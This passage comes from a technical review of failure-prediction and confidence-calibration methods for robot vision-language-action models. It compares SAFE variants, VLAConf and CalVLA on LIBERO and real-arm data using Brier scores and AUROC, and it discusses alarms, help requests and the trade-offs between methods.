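They tested the method on LIBERO-10 and on recorded attempts by two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. They kept some tasks out of training, such as three of the ten LIBERO tasks, and repeated the experiment with 21 different splits. The table gives Brier scores on the unseen tasks. The constant is again calculated for this report, from each model's overall success rate.

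| Model and robot data | Constant | Average token probability | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE's features, temporal-difference training | Token probabilities, temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.25 | 0.364 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.25 | 0.282 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.532 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
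| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.24 | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.15 | – | 0.172 | 0.097 | – |

Temporal-difference training improved SAFE's recurrent version in five of the six settings. The last column is especially useful for builders who can't read a model's internal activations. Averaged token probabilities predicted success poorly, but a network that had learned from outcomes how to interpret token probabilities did much better. UniVLA, however, succeeded so often that a constant estimate was slightly better than either trained one.

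Part of the improvement on LIBERO may come from an unintended clue, the number of steps taken so far. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until time runs out. The Brier scores compare attempts at the same fraction of their length, so a network that can count steps may recognise failures because they have gone on longer. The real-robot recordings have a fixed length for each task, which removes this clue. The method also improved the recurrent detector on these recordings, so step counting can't explain the whole benefit.

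For AUROC, the researchers removed the clue by cutting every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one. A method with temporal-difference training then ranked failures best on unseen tasks in four of the six settings. The exceptions were π0-FAST on LIBERO, where the difference was negligible, and the WidowX, where a simpler version of SAFE scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best temporal-difference method.

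Success was harder to predict on new tasks than on familiar ones. On the Franka arm, a predictor using SAFE's features and temporal-difference training had an AUROC of 0.80 for seen tasks and 0.68 for unseen ones. A predictor trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO attempts and applied directly to another robot, the WidowX, did worse still, with an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, and a Brier score of 0.413. A builder therefore needs labelled attempts from the robot that will use the estimate.

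The estimates can trigger an alarm when the predicted chance of success falls too low. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use conformal prediction on successful attempts to set the alarm threshold. If new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold, the method limits how often the alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm catches.

The estimates also helped the robot choose better movements. OpenVLA proposed ten movements at a time, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated chance of success. On three unseen tasks, this raised the success rate by 13 percentage points to 55%. The rate was 50% when the network had ordinary training. A real robot would need an accurate model of its surroundings to do the same.

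### Comparing an attempt with successful demonstrations

*VLAConf* also uses a model's internal features, so it works with flow-based models such as π0.5. It first learns what successful demonstrations look like, then uses a smaller set of labelled successes and failures to convert what it learned into a probability of success.

In the first stage, the training software gives every moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, and a network is trained to predict the list from the model's features, the robot's position and the step number. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average squared output is 1. If the same situation occurs 100 times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the +1s and −1s mostly cancel, and the expected squared output is 1/100.

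A large output indicates a situation that is rare in successful demonstrations. The step number helps because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but worrying after the robot should have lifted a bowl. The second stage takes the average or maximum of the outputs from the attempt so far and converts it into a probability of success using Platt scaling.

The table compares methods on π0.5 during simulated attempts, with results averaged over three groups of LIBERO tasks. Logistic regression here predicts the outcome directly from the model's internal features. DeepSVDD learns only from successful demonstrations and measures how unusual a new situation is.

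| Method | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.096 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf | 0.068 | 0.88 |

VLAConf ranked failures much better than logistic regression, though its Brier score was only slightly better. On a version of OpenVLA, VLAConf took 65 milliseconds per estimate, while Zollo and Zemel's method of averaging over reworded instructions took 713.

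The step number accounts for much of the benefit during an attempt. On the same version of OpenVLA, removing the step number raised the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.166, about the same as the 0.165 for reworded instructions. Removing it made little difference before the first movement. The researchers attribute the benefit to knowing the stage of the task. But if they measured the halfway point against each attempt's actual length, the network could also have used the step number to detect attempts that were running long.

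VLAConf still outperformed the method that rewords instructions when the researchers changed the objects, lighting, camera angles and other conditions. They fitted the second stage again for each altered set of tasks, so this doesn't show that a calibration remains valid when conditions change. In the physical trials described earlier, VLAConf did no better than assigning each task a constant confidence.

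The researchers also tested whether the robot could use the estimates to decide when to call for help. In each of 300 simulated attempts, low confidence could trigger one short handover to an expert policy. This happened in 10% of attempts and raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. A similar amount of help raised it to 89.7% when given at random and 91.0% when given at a fixed time.

At a help rate of 30%, VLAConf succeeded in 92.0% of attempts, while the fixed-time rule succeeded in 94.0% with help in only 27%. The researchers chose which attempts would get help after looking at recordings of complete attempts without help, but a robot in use would have to decide before seeing how its attempt developed.

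### Changing the action probabilities themselves

The methods above leave the robot's control model unchanged and interpret its output or internal features. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) instead trains OpenVLA so that its action probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, which removes the need for a separate failure detector.

The training pairs a moment from a success with a moment from a failure at the same task, at a similar fraction of each attempt's length. If c⁺ is the average token probability in the successful attempt and c⁻ the average in the failed one, the loss is

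$$\big[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\big]^2$$

If the successful attempt has a value of 0.70 and the failed one 0.65, the loss is (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. The loss is zero when the successful attempt's value is at least 0.2 higher. This trains the model to rank attempts, but it doesn't calibrate their values.

Godwin split 500 starting positions from LIBERO-10 into 350 for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. He averaged the AUROC measured at 130 and 260 steps into the attempts, and the second measurement included only attempts that were still running. The table compares CalVLA, trained three times from different random seeds, with the original model and three small networks that read its internal features.

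| Method | AUROC for failures | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original action probabilities | 0.45 | 58% |
| Network reading one moment | 0.61 | 58% |
| Network averaging recent moments | 0.62 | 58% |
| Linear readout | 0.64 | 58% |
| CalVLA, average of three runs | 0.74 | 55% |

The original probabilities ranked failures slightly worse than chance, and training on outcomes improved them considerably. The original score used the least certain part of each command, while CalVLA's used the average of all seven parts. When Godwin used the least certain part for both, CalVLA's AUROC was still 0.73, so the choice of score doesn't explain the gain.

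However, CalVLA didn't clearly beat the linear readout. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.01 to 0.20. The readout trains only 4,097 parameters, compared with about 8.4 million for CalVLA, and it can't make the robot's movements worse because it doesn't change them.

CalVLA's training changes the probabilities the model assigns to movements. The three trained versions completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test tasks, compared with 58 for the original model. The average drop of three tasks could be due to chance, but the training could also plausibly have caused it. When an attempt fails, the training can lower the probabilities of good movements made before the mistake. Raising the probability of one successful movement can also make others that would work equally well less likely. Godwin didn't test these explanations.

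A builder with access to OpenVLA's internal features should therefore try the linear readout first. It needs the same kind of labelled successes and failures, and if it predicts failure poorly, the robot can still do everything it could before.
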